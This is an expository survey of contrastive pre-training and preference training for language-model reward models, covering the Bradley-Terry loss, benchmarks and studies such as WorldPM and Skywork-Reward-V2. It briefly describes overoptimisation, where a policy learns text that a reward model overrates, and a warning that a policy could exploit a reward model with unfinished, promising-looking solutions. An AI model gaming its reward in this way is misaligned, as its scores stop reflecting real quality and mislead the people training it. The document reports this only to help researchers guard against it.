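# Contrastive pre-training of reward models and its effect on preference accuracy

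## Reward models, preference accuracy and contrastive training

A reward model is a neural network that gives a response to a prompt a single number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of language models use it because human judgments are in limited supply, while a network can score millions of responses during training. They usually train it on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. Contrastive pre-training adds an earlier stage, and in some experiments replaces the marked pairs altogether. In this stage, the reward model learns to score matching outputs above mismatched ones. How the data were made determines which outputs match, so nobody has to judge them. For instance, a passage from a web page matches its true continuation but not a continuation from another page. Since 2025, research groups have tried this with web text, image captions,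 and responses that count as matching if they come from the same language model. Such data cost very little, but it is much less clear that learning to spot matches teaches a network anything about what people prefer.

### How a reward model learns from preferences

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design of a reward model. A pre-trained language model, called the backbone, takes the prompt and response as one sequence and turns the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a long vector of numbers. One added linear layer then maps that vector to a single score. In the paper's example, the prompt is a question about what mitochondria do in a cell. RM-Mistral-7B, a public reward model, gives 1.23 to a short, correct answer about energy and −0.92 to a longer answer that wrongly describes protein synthesis. The two scores alone do not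 show whether the error or the length lowered the second score.

Training a reward model requires comparisons between responses. In the standard procedure, described in *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick one, and each choice becomes a trio of prompt, chosen response and rejected response. The annotator can also be a language model, as in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), where GPT-4o judged the 270,000 pairs in one of the two collections used to train the paper's own reward models.

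The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write r(x, a) for the score of response a to prompt x. The model then gives the probability that an annotator prefers a to b as

P(a preferred to b) = exp r(x, a) / (exp r(x, a) + exp r(x, b)) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choices people really made. For a single pair this is the Bradley-Terry loss:

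loss = −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response).

If a reward model gives two responses scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that an annotator will prefer the first response 69% of the time. If the annotator does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator prefers the other one, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Each training step raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore change the model little.

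The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction and loss as 1.2 and 0.4, and adding any amount c(x) to all the scores for a prompt would leave the fit to the data unchanged, even if the amount differed between prompts. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) lists this freedom among the things that can harm reward learning. Scores of 1.2 on one prompt and 0.4 on another therefore don't show which response is better. Within a prompt, the size of the gap determines the strength of the predicted preference, so doubling both scores in the example raises it from 0.69 to 0.83.

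### Two ways to use the score

The simpler use is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model's weights do not change. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way with N = 16, using the same language model to generate all the candidates, and graded the selected responses on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Because the procedure only compares responses to the same prompt, the arbitrary c(x) does not affect the choice, and only the order of the scores matters.

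Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the language model itself. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy, and it helps to think of it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The danger is that the policy finds text which the reward model overrates, so that the score climbs while true quality falls, a failure known as overoptimisation. Trainers therefore charge the policy for moving away from where it started. With π for the policy and π₀ for the starting policy, they maximise

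average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), and β sets the price. Malik and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main PPO runs.

The optimal policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Again c(x) cancels, because it multiplies every response to the prompt by the same factor. But reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-N, responds to the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose the starting policy was equally likely to give the two responses with scores 1.2 and 0.4. The optimal policy prefers the first by about 5 to 1 at β = 0.5, and by e^16 (nearly nine million) to 1 at β = 0.05, though no real training run gets that far.

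### Preference accuracy and the test sets

Preference accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing gives 50%. The size of the gap between the two scores does not matter, so 1.2 against 0.4 counts the same as 1.2 against 1.19. Accuracy also depends on how reliable the labels are. According to Lambert and colleagues, the highest achievable accuracy on older test sets is somewhere between 60 and 70%, because the annotators did not always agree with one another. An accuracy of 68% can therefore be close to the best possible result on one test set and a poor result on another.

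Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench partly to get around this, by collecting pairs where one response is better for a reason that someone can check. It has 2,985 prompts in four sections (chat, harder chat, safety, reasoning), each with one chosen and one rejected response, so random guessing would score 50%. In many pairs the rejected response is a program with a bug or a harmful answer that the model should have refused to give. One chat prompt asks how many times the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" occur in a paragraph about the rainforest. The chosen response counts "Amazon" twice and the rejected one counts it once, but the paragraph contains the word seven times. So even in a set that people checked by hand, the chosen response is sometimes wrong, only less so than the rejected one.

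RewardBench 2 is the harder successor to RewardBench, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it on average. Malik and colleagues took most of its 1,865 prompts from previously unreleased conversations between real users and chatbots. Most items have one chosen response and three rejected ones, and the reward model must score the chosen one highest, which lowers chance accuracy to 25%. One prompt asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The chosen response says it is acute and scalene, while all three rejected responses call it obtuse, one of them claiming that 80° is greater than 90°. The sixth subset, Ties, is small and uses questions with many right answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"). Its score depends on whether every right answer beats every wrong one and whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. *Beyond Rubrics*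 (2026) leaves out the 102 Ties items and keeps the other 1,763, so RewardBench 2 scores from different papers may not cover the same items.

The third test set, *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), covers 49 kinds of situation, 37 about helpfulness and 12 about harmlessness. GPT-4 labelled the responses by listing up to five features that a good response to each prompt should have, then rating every response from 1 to 5 against that list. RMB uses the ratings to build pairs and lists. A pair is two responses to the same prompt whose ratings differ, but by less than 2.5 points, and chance accuracy is 50%. A list has one winner and at least two lower-rated losers, and the reward model passes only if it scores the winner above all of them, so chance accuracy is at most one in three. The harmlessness items test more than whether a response refuses or complies. On a question that touches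 someone's privacy, for example, a response that declines and then offers proper guidance can beat a bare refusal.

GPT-4 wrote RMB's preference labels, so accuracy on RMB measures agreement with GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues asked human annotators to judge a random sample of the pairs, and the annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. A reward model that matched those annotators exactly would score no higher. Accuracy also depends on whether the responses are compared in pairs or in lists. Starling-RM-34B, a large public reward model, scores 77.4% on RMB's helpfulness pairs but 60.4% on the lists, even though the responses come from the same pool.

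### What contrastive training learns

Contrastive learning trains a network to tell a positive example from one or more negatives. For reward models, the positive is the matching output and the negatives are mismatched ones. With a single negative, the loss is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss, with "matching" in place of "chosen". With several negatives, the loss replaces the sigmoid with the exponential of the positive's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, analyse this loss as a form of noise-contrastive estimation, which fits a probability model without summing over every possible output. Their analysis can be used to work out what the scores converge to.

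Fix a prompt x. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the source of positives produces the response y, and q(y|x) the probability that the source of negatives does. Draw one response from each source and shuffle the two, so that an observer sees a and b without knowing which is which. Either a came from p and b from q, or the reverse, and so

P(a is the positive) = p(a|x) q(b|x) / (p(a|x) q(b|x) + p(b|x) q(a|x)).

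Dividing top and bottom by q(a|x) q(b|x) turns the right-hand side into

σ( log[p(a|x)/q(a|x)] − log[p(b|x)/q(b|x)] ).

The network's own estimate of this probability is σ(s(x, a) − s(x, b)), where s is its score. A logarithmic loss is lowest, on average, when the estimate equals the true probability. The two expressions agree for every pair when

s(x, y) = log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) + c(x).

The best possible score is the logarithm of a density ratio, which measures how much more likely the response is under the source of positives than under the source of negatives, plus a free constant c(x) that appears for the same reason as before. This result assumes plenty of data, a network flexible enough to represent the ratio, and a source of negatives that could produce any of the responses. Ma and Collins prove that the ranking form of the loss recovers the right distribution with any number of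 negatives from one upwards, and that using more makes the estimate more precise for a given amount of data. (They subtract log q inside the loss, which leaves them with log p alone. Without this correction, the score keeps the whole ratio.) A variant that classifies each response separately as positive or negative needs a stronger assumption, because its score must also get the constant for each prompt right.

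The ideal score, log(p/q), therefore depends as much on q, the distribution of negatives, as on p, the distribution of positives. For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of Australia, and the source of positives might answer "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 30%. If the negatives come from a weaker model that answers "Canberra" 20% of the time and "Sydney" 70%, the ideal scores are log 3 = 1.10 and log(3/7) = −0.85, so the network learns to prefer the right answer. If the negatives come from a model that gives each answer as often as the source of positives and differs only in phrasing, the ratio is 1 and the score is zero for both answers. The network then learns only about phrasing, and it could perform the contrastive task perfectly while scoring the right and wrong answers the same.

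When the negatives are answers to other questions, the network mostly learns relevance. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" each appear once in a thousand of these negatives, their scores are log 600 = 6.4 and log 300 = 5.7. Both are far above the score of any text unrelated to Australia, but the right answer scores only 0.7 higher than the wrong one. When the negatives follow the overall frequency of responses across all prompts, the score is the pointwise mutual information, which Ma and Collins also trace in a well-known method for learning word vectors. The score reflects people's preferences only where the positives and negatives differ in something people care about, and how often they do depends on the choice of negatives.

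*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) interprets ordinary preference training in the same way, since the loss is the same, and derives the Bradley-Terry loss as a contrastive objective with one positive and one negative. The derivation assumes that all chosen responses come from one language model and all rejected responses from another. This assumption is convenient but unrealistic. Both responses in a pair may well come from the same model, and a response that beats a bad rival could lose to a good one. Human labels also carry information about the comparison itself, which a pair of sources need not contain. The density-ratio result fits contrastive pre-training far better, because there the experimenter chooses two actual sources.

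### Other methods with the same name

Two other techniques are also called "contrastive" and are easy to confuse with the pre-training of reward models. One is Contrastive Preference Learning, which Hejna and colleagues tested on simulated robot arms. People compare two stretches of behaviour, and the loss has the familiar pairwise form, but it uses the log-probabilities that the policy assigns to its own actions, summed over each stretch, instead of a reward model's scores. Training therefore produces a policy directly, without a reward model. This also removes the free constant, since probabilities must add up to one.

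Contrastive rewards are used during reinforcement learning, after the reward model is trained. The trainer scores one or more baseline responses to the same prompt and subtracts their score from that of each new response. The reward model does not change, but the subtraction removes any prompt-only term c(x) it learned. Researchers have tried this to guard against errors in the reward model.

Contrastive pre-training changes the reward model before any policy is trained against it. An experiment should test whether it raises preference accuracy over a reward model with the same backbone and preference labels but no contrastive stage. It should also test whether a policy trained against the resulting reward model is better by some measure other than that model's own scores. The first test takes an afternoon with a benchmark, while the second takes a full training run for every reward model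 compared. Both are needed because higher preference accuracy does not guarantee a better policy.

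## Adding a contrastive term to ordinary preference training

Before researchers tried to replace preference labels with matching, they kept the labels and added contrastive pairs to the data or a contrastive term to the loss. Their results show one thing that a reward model trained only on preferences doesn't learn, and how strongly the outcome depends on the choice of negatives.

### Responses swapped between similar prompts

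*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts with a test called Contrast Instructions. The test pairs prompts that are worded alike but need different responses, then swaps the responses. For instance, one prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the other asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). On the first prompt, a reward model should score the first list above the second. The pairs come from four public datasets with human rankings, covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrase. To find them automatically, Shen and colleagues turned each prompt into a vector and kept pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, because prompts in that range are similar enough to confuse a model but rarely ask for the same thing.

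The test gives two figures. Response consistency is the share of cases in which a prompt's own response scores higher than the swapped one. Instruction consistency is the share in which a response scores higher with its own prompt than with the other. Guessing gives 50% on both. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B and trained in the standard way averaged 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency. Human judges reached 82.8% and 81.7%, but they were three of the paper's own authors, voting on 100 examples.

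The low instruction consistency is not very surprising, since the Bradley-Terry loss does not make scores on different prompts comparable. The low response consistency is more surprising, because both scores belong to the same prompt. The likely cause is that both responses in an ordinary preference pair address the same prompt. Relevance therefore seldom separates the chosen response from the rejected one, and training does little to teach the model which response belongs to which prompt. These reward models had an accuracy of 75.6% on ordinary test pairs from the same four datasets, which did not reveal the problem.

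Shen and colleagues then trained reward models on swapped pairs. Response consistency rose to 64.2% and instruction consistency to 62.9%. They call this comparison unfair because the training pairs had the same format as the test, yet the models still scored almost 19 points below the human judges. Learning to match responses to prompts improved matching a great deal but barely improved preference accuracy on ordinary pairs, which rose from 75.6% to 76.6%. Two methods that did not use the test's format, replacing words with synonyms during training and averaging a response's score with those of similar training examples, together raised accuracy on ordinary pairs even less, to 75.9%.

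The effect on a trained policy was larger than one point of accuracy would suggest. Shen and colleagues trained two LLaMA-7B policies on questions from Stack Exchange, one against a standard reward model and one against a reward model trained on swapped pairs. Human raters judged their responses to 500 test questions. The average usefulness rating rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, a statistically significant increase, while relevance (92.4% against 92.2%) and factual accuracy (49.1% against 50.0%) hardly changed. On MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades responses from 1 to 10, the score rose from 3.44 to 3.89 in single-turn conversations and from 2.39 to 3.18 in longer ones.

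Relevance did not improve, which is odd because one would expect swapped pairs to teach it. Perhaps it had little room to improve at 92%. The experiment also included only two policies and did not control for the amount or kind of data used to train each reward model, so part of the gain could come from something other than the swapping. The method still depended on human labels. Nobody has to judge a swapped pair, but its responses are the ones that people had already ranked highest.

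### A contrastive loss on hidden states

By January 2024 researchers were also using contrastive learning to help reward models separate chosen from rejected responses, hoping the models would generalise better. Later that year, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in detail in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*. The backbone produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every token of a response, but the score comes from the last one alone, so the preference loss affects the others only indirectly. Nath and colleagues added a loss that acts on those earlier hidden states directly.

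For each preference pair, the training procedure picks two tokens from the preferred response, one earlier and one later. Their hidden states, h₁ and h₂, form the positive pair. It then picks another token from the preferred response and any token from the rejected one, and their hidden states, h₃ and h₄, form the negative pair. With cos for cosine similarity, the contrastive loss is

−log σ(cos(h₁, h₂)) − log(1 − σ(cos(h₃, h₄))),

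and the total loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus 0.5 times this term. Training pulls the hidden states of a good response towards one another and pushes them away from those of a bad response to the same prompt.

The loss comes from goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how likely it is to reach a given state from its current one. Nath and colleagues treat a later point in a good response as the goal, so an early token's hidden state should reflect whether the response is on course to be good. They describe the similarity as an approximate Q-value, meaning the reward one can expect from this point onwards. The approximation has a compressed range because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, which keeps the sigmoid between 0.27 and 0.73. The loss would ideally make the similarity equal to the logarithm of a density ratio, so the largest ratio the similarity can represent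 is e, or about 2.7.

Their main experiments were in mathematics. They built 257,584 pairs from solutions that another language model, Mixtral-8x7B, wrote for the training problems of GSM8k (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder ones). Each pair has one solution with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer, so the labels came from an answer key. The baseline used the same 7-billion-parameter backbone and was trained on the same pairs, but with only the Bradley-Terry loss.

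The results are in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The last column of the table shows an ablation that took goal states from arbitrary responses, which could belong to other problems.

| Test problems | Preference loss only | With contrastive term | Contrastive term, random goal states |
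|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 0.805 | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| MATH | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.626 |
| algebra222 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.832 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| ASDiv | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.723 |
| MAWPS | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.760 |
| SVAMP | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.802 |

The contrastive term raised AUROC on all seven sets, including the five whose problems came from different sources than the training data. The baseline differs only in the loss, so the comparison isolates the term's effect. In the ablation, whether the term helped depended on the choice of negatives. With random goal states, the gain on GSM8k and MATH nearly disappeared, and the reward model did worse on four of the five out-of-domain sets than it did without the term. This fits the density-ratio account, in which a model learns mostly relevance from negatives taken from other prompts.

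The position of the tokens also mattered. When Nath and colleagues took both goal states from the last tenth of the responses, AUROC fell to the baseline's 0.761 on SVAMP and below the baseline on MAWPS and algebra222. This sensitivity to a sampling detail is a reason for some caution about the out-of-domain gains, particularly as the paper lists a single random seed for training the mathematics reward models.

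The AUROC figures compare solutions to different problems, so they could improve merely because scores had become more comparable between prompts. Best-of-N selection avoids this by comparing only solutions to the same problem. From 50 solutions to each problem, the baseline reward model picked a correct one 80.8% of the time on GSM8k and 43.8% on MATH, compared with 84.6% and 51.7% for the contrastive model. The improvement therefore holds within prompts. However, taking the most common final answer among all 50 solutions, without any reward model, was more accurate than either, at 84.8% and 55.6%. The contrastive reward model was more useful as a filter before the vote. The most common answer among its five top-scoring solutions was correct 86.2% of the time on GSM8k and 59.7% on MATH, compared with 84.3% and 54.0% for the baseline's top five.

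Nath and colleagues also trained policies with PPO against each reward model, keeping the other settings the same. Averaged over four runs, the policy trained against the contrastive reward model was more accurate on all seven sets, by an average of 1.7 points weighted by set size. On MATH it reached 45.1%, while the policy trained against the baseline reward model reached 43.4%, no better than the starting policy's 43.6%. On GSM8k they reached 80.5% and 79.3%, respectively. The confidence intervals are narrow for most sets, but they don't account for variation from retraining the reward models, because the runs differed only in how the policy's training began and in the order of its data.

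On MATH, a gain of 0.09 in AUROC led to a gain of 1.7 points in the policy's accuracy. Nath and colleagues suggest that the gain shrank because the reward models were trained on Mixtral's solutions but used to score another model's. They also warn that a policy might learn to exploit the contrastive reward model by writing unfinished solutions that look promising. These can score highly because the score and the similarity to a goal depend on the same hidden states. To check for this, they ran PPO for five times as long. The policy trained against the contrastive reward model stayed ahead on all seven sets, by 0.5 to 3.6 points, and neither policy showed a lasting fall in accuracy.

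The evidence on human preferences is thinner. Nath and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B on about 169,000 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, in which people had chosen between two responses from an assistant. Accuracy on about 8,550 test pairs rose from 68.2% without the contrastive term to 70.5% with it. With that many test pairs, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in which pairs were selected, and accuracy around 70% may already be close to the limit set by disagreement between annotators. Nath and colleagues did not repeat the ablation with random goal states on these data or use this reward model for reinforcement learning. They used its hidden states to steer Llama 3 as it generated text, and GPT-4 judged the steered responses more helpful than those of a fine-tuned baseline in 54.8% of comparisons.

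### Contrasting single steps of reasoning

More recent work applies the pairwise loss to parts of a response. A process reward model scores each step in a chain of reasoning rather than the whole response. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that such models score wrong steps too highly when they look plausible. They trace part of the problem to the labels. In PRM800K, a widely used dataset of labelled steps, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are, because one error can make a solution wrong even when many of its steps are correct. Developers usually train on these labels by having the model classify each step separately as correct or incorrect, and the resulting models are biased towards "correct". Qwen-PRM-7B, for example, accepts 95% of the correct steps on a test set called PRMBench, but also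 69% of the incorrect ones.

The remedy, PRISM, replaces this loss with what Agrawal and colleagues call a step-contrastive loss. This is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to pairs of steps instead of pairs of responses. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect step that continue the same partial solution, so correct steps can no longer dominate the training.

PRM800K's labels yield only about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, PRISM takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a wrong continuation of an earlier point. For example, when solving a quadratic equation, writing down the root counts as wrong if the simplification that leads to it is still missing. This brings the total to roughly 220,000 pairs, so nearly nine in ten come from the order of the steps. These negatives are relevant to the problem, unlike steps from other problems, which Agrawal and colleagues reject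 as too easy. But the later step may be true, and a capable solver may be right to skip ahead. A model trained on these pairs therefore learns partly whether steps are correct and partly how quickly PRM800K's solutions proceed.

Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM cut the share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%. They also give a reason to care more about these errors than about the rejection of good steps. Suppose a checker passes every correct response and a fraction α of the incorrect ones, and that a fraction p of the policy's responses are correct. Best-of-N then picks at random among the responses that pass, and as N grows its chance of picking a correct one approaches

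p / (p + (1 − p)α).

With half the responses correct, a checker that passes 69% of the wrong ones limits best-of-N to about 59%, however many responses the policy writes. At 47% the limit is 68%. A checker that sometimes rejects correct responses but never passes a wrong one has no such limit, and merely needs more samples. (The formula concerns whole responses, so PRISM's error rates for single steps do not translate directly into these limits.)

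The largest reported gains are 33% for best-of-N and 22% for guided decoding, in which the reward model steers the policy step by step. These figures are for the whole method, which combines the new loss with the lookahead negatives and a schedule that gradually introduces harder pairs, so they do not show how much the loss alone contributes. Agrawal and colleagues isolated the loss in a simulation by training two identical networks on the same matched pairs. The network trained with the pairwise loss ranked close pairs more accurately than the one that judged each step separately.

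PRISM needs no new labels, but it still relies on the human step labels in PRM800K, much as Nath and colleagues relied on answer keys and human choices. POLAR (2025) and the 2026 reward models trained on web text instead get the pairs for their contrastive stage from ungraded text.

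## Pre-training on large sets of labelled comparisons

When human labels are scarce, the main alternative to contrastive pre-training is to find labels from other sources. Forum readers vote on millions of answers, and public datasets contain tens of millions of comparisons judged by language models. These labels cost little more than contrastive pairs and, unlike them, record an opinion about quality.

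### Forum votes before human labels

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a stage between a language model's ordinary pre-training and its training on human preferences. They called it preference model pre-training, where "preference model" is another name for a reward model. The largest source of comparisons was Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, which provided 5.8 million pairs of answers ranked by upvotes, with a bonus for the answer the asker accepted. Reddit provided 1.1 million pairs of comments, also ranked by votes. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism, with the restored text treated as the better version.

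Askell and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on seven smaller datasets, including human choices between summaries, a test of common sense and several collections of moral judgments. With 500 training pairs, the earlier pre-training on comparisons clearly raised average accuracy in models above about a billion parameters, but not in smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less.

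Askell and colleagues obtained this lasting gain only when they combined the pairwise loss with training the model to predict the better text of each pair word by word. Models pre-trained with the pairwise loss alone did better than models that skipped this stage when fine-tuning data were very scarce, but worse when there were more data. They suspect that the pairwise loss alone lets a model rely on trivial cues such as length. Contrastive pre-training with a pairwise loss carries the same risk, since mismatched outputs can differ in many superficial ways.

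Learning a forum's ranking can also interfere with later fine-tuning. Askell and colleagues got better transfer by turning each pair into two separate judgments, in which the model had to prefer the label "good" to "bad" for the better text and "bad" to "good" for the worse one. Compared with training on the ranking itself, this raised accuracy by about 5 points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and 2 points after 5,000. They suggest that a model that has learned one detailed ranking must partly unlearn it when the next dataset ranks things differently.

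One of their experiments was already close to contrastive pre-training. They kept the higher-voted Reddit text in each pair and replaced the other with text from a language model they had trained to imitate such posts. Votes still selected the good text, but the label now depended on whether a person or a machine wrote it. Pre-training on these pairs transferred much better than pre-training on votes to the common-sense test and somewhat better to the summaries, with mixed results on the moral judgments. However, all the wrong answers in the common-sense test and many of the summaries came from language models. A reward model that had only learned to recognise machine-written text would have had an advantage there, so the gain may have little to do with quality.

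### Fifteen million votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea with much more data and newer models. They used the Bradley-Terry loss to train Qwen2.5 backbones of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs (about 30 billion tokens). The chosen answer in each pair was the one with more net votes.

Stack Exchange was chosen as the source of pairs after the 7-billion-parameter backbone was trained separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The resulting reward models scored 84.4% on RewardBench with Stack Exchange, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora. The topic mattered much less than the forum, since pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone gave 83.3%. The size of the vote margin had no consistent effect.

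Wang and colleagues then tracked the loss on a range of test sets as the training data grew. On responses with planted flaws, such as factual errors or off-topic answers, the loss fell steadily at every model size. On questions with a checkable answer, the largest model improved on all six test sets, the middle one improved slightly on two but got worse on some of the harder ones, and the smallest improved on none.

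Although the method is meant to teach preferences, training on more votes did not help on tests of taste at any model size, and sometimes the loss rose. These tests used visitors' choices on Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots), expert ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset, and the GPT-4 labels in RMB.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of this result to length and formatting. Early in training, the reward model ranked 82% of the forum pairs correctly when the chosen answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. With more training, the first figure stayed roughly level while the second kept rising, so the model came to depend less on length. Chatbot Arena visitors and GPT-4, however, still seem to favour long, heavily formatted answers. After a statistical correction for style, the largest model did better than the middle one on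 most of these tests, but additional training data still brought no improvement, for which Wang and colleagues give no definite reason.

WorldPM was more useful as a starting point for ordinary preference training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on three preference datasets of very different sizes and compared the results with those from the same backbones fine-tuned without forum pre-training. The table gives style-corrected accuracy, first without forum pre-training and then with it. The third column is the unweighted average over all 18 reward-model tests, and the last column is the Chatbot Arena test alone.

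| Backbone | Preference pairs | Average accuracy (%) | Chatbot Arena votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 7,000 | 75.8 → 78.5 | 63.3 → 64.9 |
| 7 billion | 100,000 | 76.7 → 77.8 | 63.2 → 63.9 |
| 7 billion | 800,000 | 78.6 → 79.9 | 66.2 → 66.8 |
| 72 billion | 7,000 | 78.0 → 81.3 | 64.8 → 66.7 |
| 72 billion | 100,000 | 79.6 → 81.0 | 65.1 → 66.9 |
| 72 billion | 800,000 | 82.0 → 82.3 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

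The forum stage raised the larger model's average accuracy by 3.3 points with 7,000 preference pairs. With 800,000 pairs, the average gain was 0.3 points, and accuracy fell on seven of the 18 tests. Forum votes plus 7,000 preference pairs did almost as well on average as 800,000 preference pairs without the votes, but the 800,000 pairs gave clearly higher accuracy on the Chatbot Arena test. The largest gain was in judging code, where the 72-billion-parameter model with 7,000 pairs went from 60.8% to 69.3%. Wang and colleagues report this as 14% because they give relative gains.

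They also tested whether the better reward models led to better responses. In best-of-64 selection with the 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on 7,000 pairs, the forum stage raised the score on Arena Hard, where a language model judges the responses, from 65.9 to 70.3. With fine-tuning on 800,000 pairs, the forum stage raised the Arena Hard score from 72.4 to 74.6 but lowered the score on a similar test, AlpacaEval, from 53.2 to 51.0.

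For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on their company's own preference data, starting one of them from WorldPM. They used each to train the reasoning model QwQ-32B with GRPO, an algorithm that rewards responses for scoring above the average of a group sampled from the same prompt. The policy trained with the WorldPM-based reward model scored higher on all eight benchmarks. Its code score was 64.5 rather than 56.6 and its creative writing score 78.1 rather than 73.5, but its AlpacaEval score was only 91.0 rather than 90.9. The four largest gains were on in-house tests, and Wang and colleagues give no results from repeated runs. Still, the experiment measures the trained policy, which few studies of reward-model pre-training do.

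### Forty million comparisons, sorted for quality

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million comparison pairs from more than 40 public preference datasets instead of forums. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models. Many of the original labels were unreliable, so the team spent most of its effort deciding which ones to trust.

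The first stage used human annotators and covered fewer than a million pairs. The annotators verified pairs under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and language models to check facts and code, but made the final decisions themselves. Several language models labelled other pairs, with similar human-verified examples in the prompt. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones. They then retrieved new pairs similar to those in the test, taking more for the pairs that were harder for the reward model. They retrieved eight for each pair it ranked wrongly and 8(1 − p), rounded up, for each pair it ranked correctly with probability p. They repeated this cycle eight times.

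The second stage sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. If the first-stage reward model's preference matched a pair's existing label, the pair could stay without relabelling. Otherwise, the language models judged it again. Another reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided a further check. This left 26 million pairs, which Liu and colleagues used to train reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. An experimental version, called 40M, was also trained on discarded pairs with the chosen and rejected responses swapped.

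To separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on sorted and unsorted data from an early collection of 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unsorted pairs did not improve on the reward model they started with. With sorted pairs, the average benchmark score kept rising as the data grew, and adding discarded pairs with their labels swapped raised it further. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 sorted pairs, or 1.8% of the collection, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

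Smaller experiments, limited to the first of the eight rounds, tested what improved the quality of the data. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and giving them similar human-labelled examples added another 0.9. Human filtering raised the score by 2.3 points. The annotation method also made a large difference. The starting model scored 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good response should contain, and to 74.2 with the full protocol, which included search engines and language models. The annotators labelled a different set of pairs in each condition, and the sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotation could be noise, but the 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is much too large to be explained that way.

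Six of the eight finished models had higher average scores than every earlier open reward model that Liu and colleagues tested, while the two smallest scored below the best earlier model. The table gives scores in per cent for three of the eight and for INF-ORM, the previous leader. The last column averages seven benchmarks, including three that the table leaves out.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RMB | Chatbot Arena votes | Average of seven |
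|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM (Llama 3.1, 70 billion) | 95.1 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 64.2 | 73.8 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 8 billion) | 93.7 | 78.2 | 81.2 | 70.6 | 79.3 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8 billion) | 96.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 85.8 |
| Skywork-V2, 40M version (Llama 3.1, 8 billion) | 97.8 | 86.5 | 89.3 | 79.8 | 88.6 |

The Llama version beats the Qwen version by 6.5 points on average, although the two have the same size and training data. A comparison between pre-training methods can therefore be very misleading if the reward models have different backbones.

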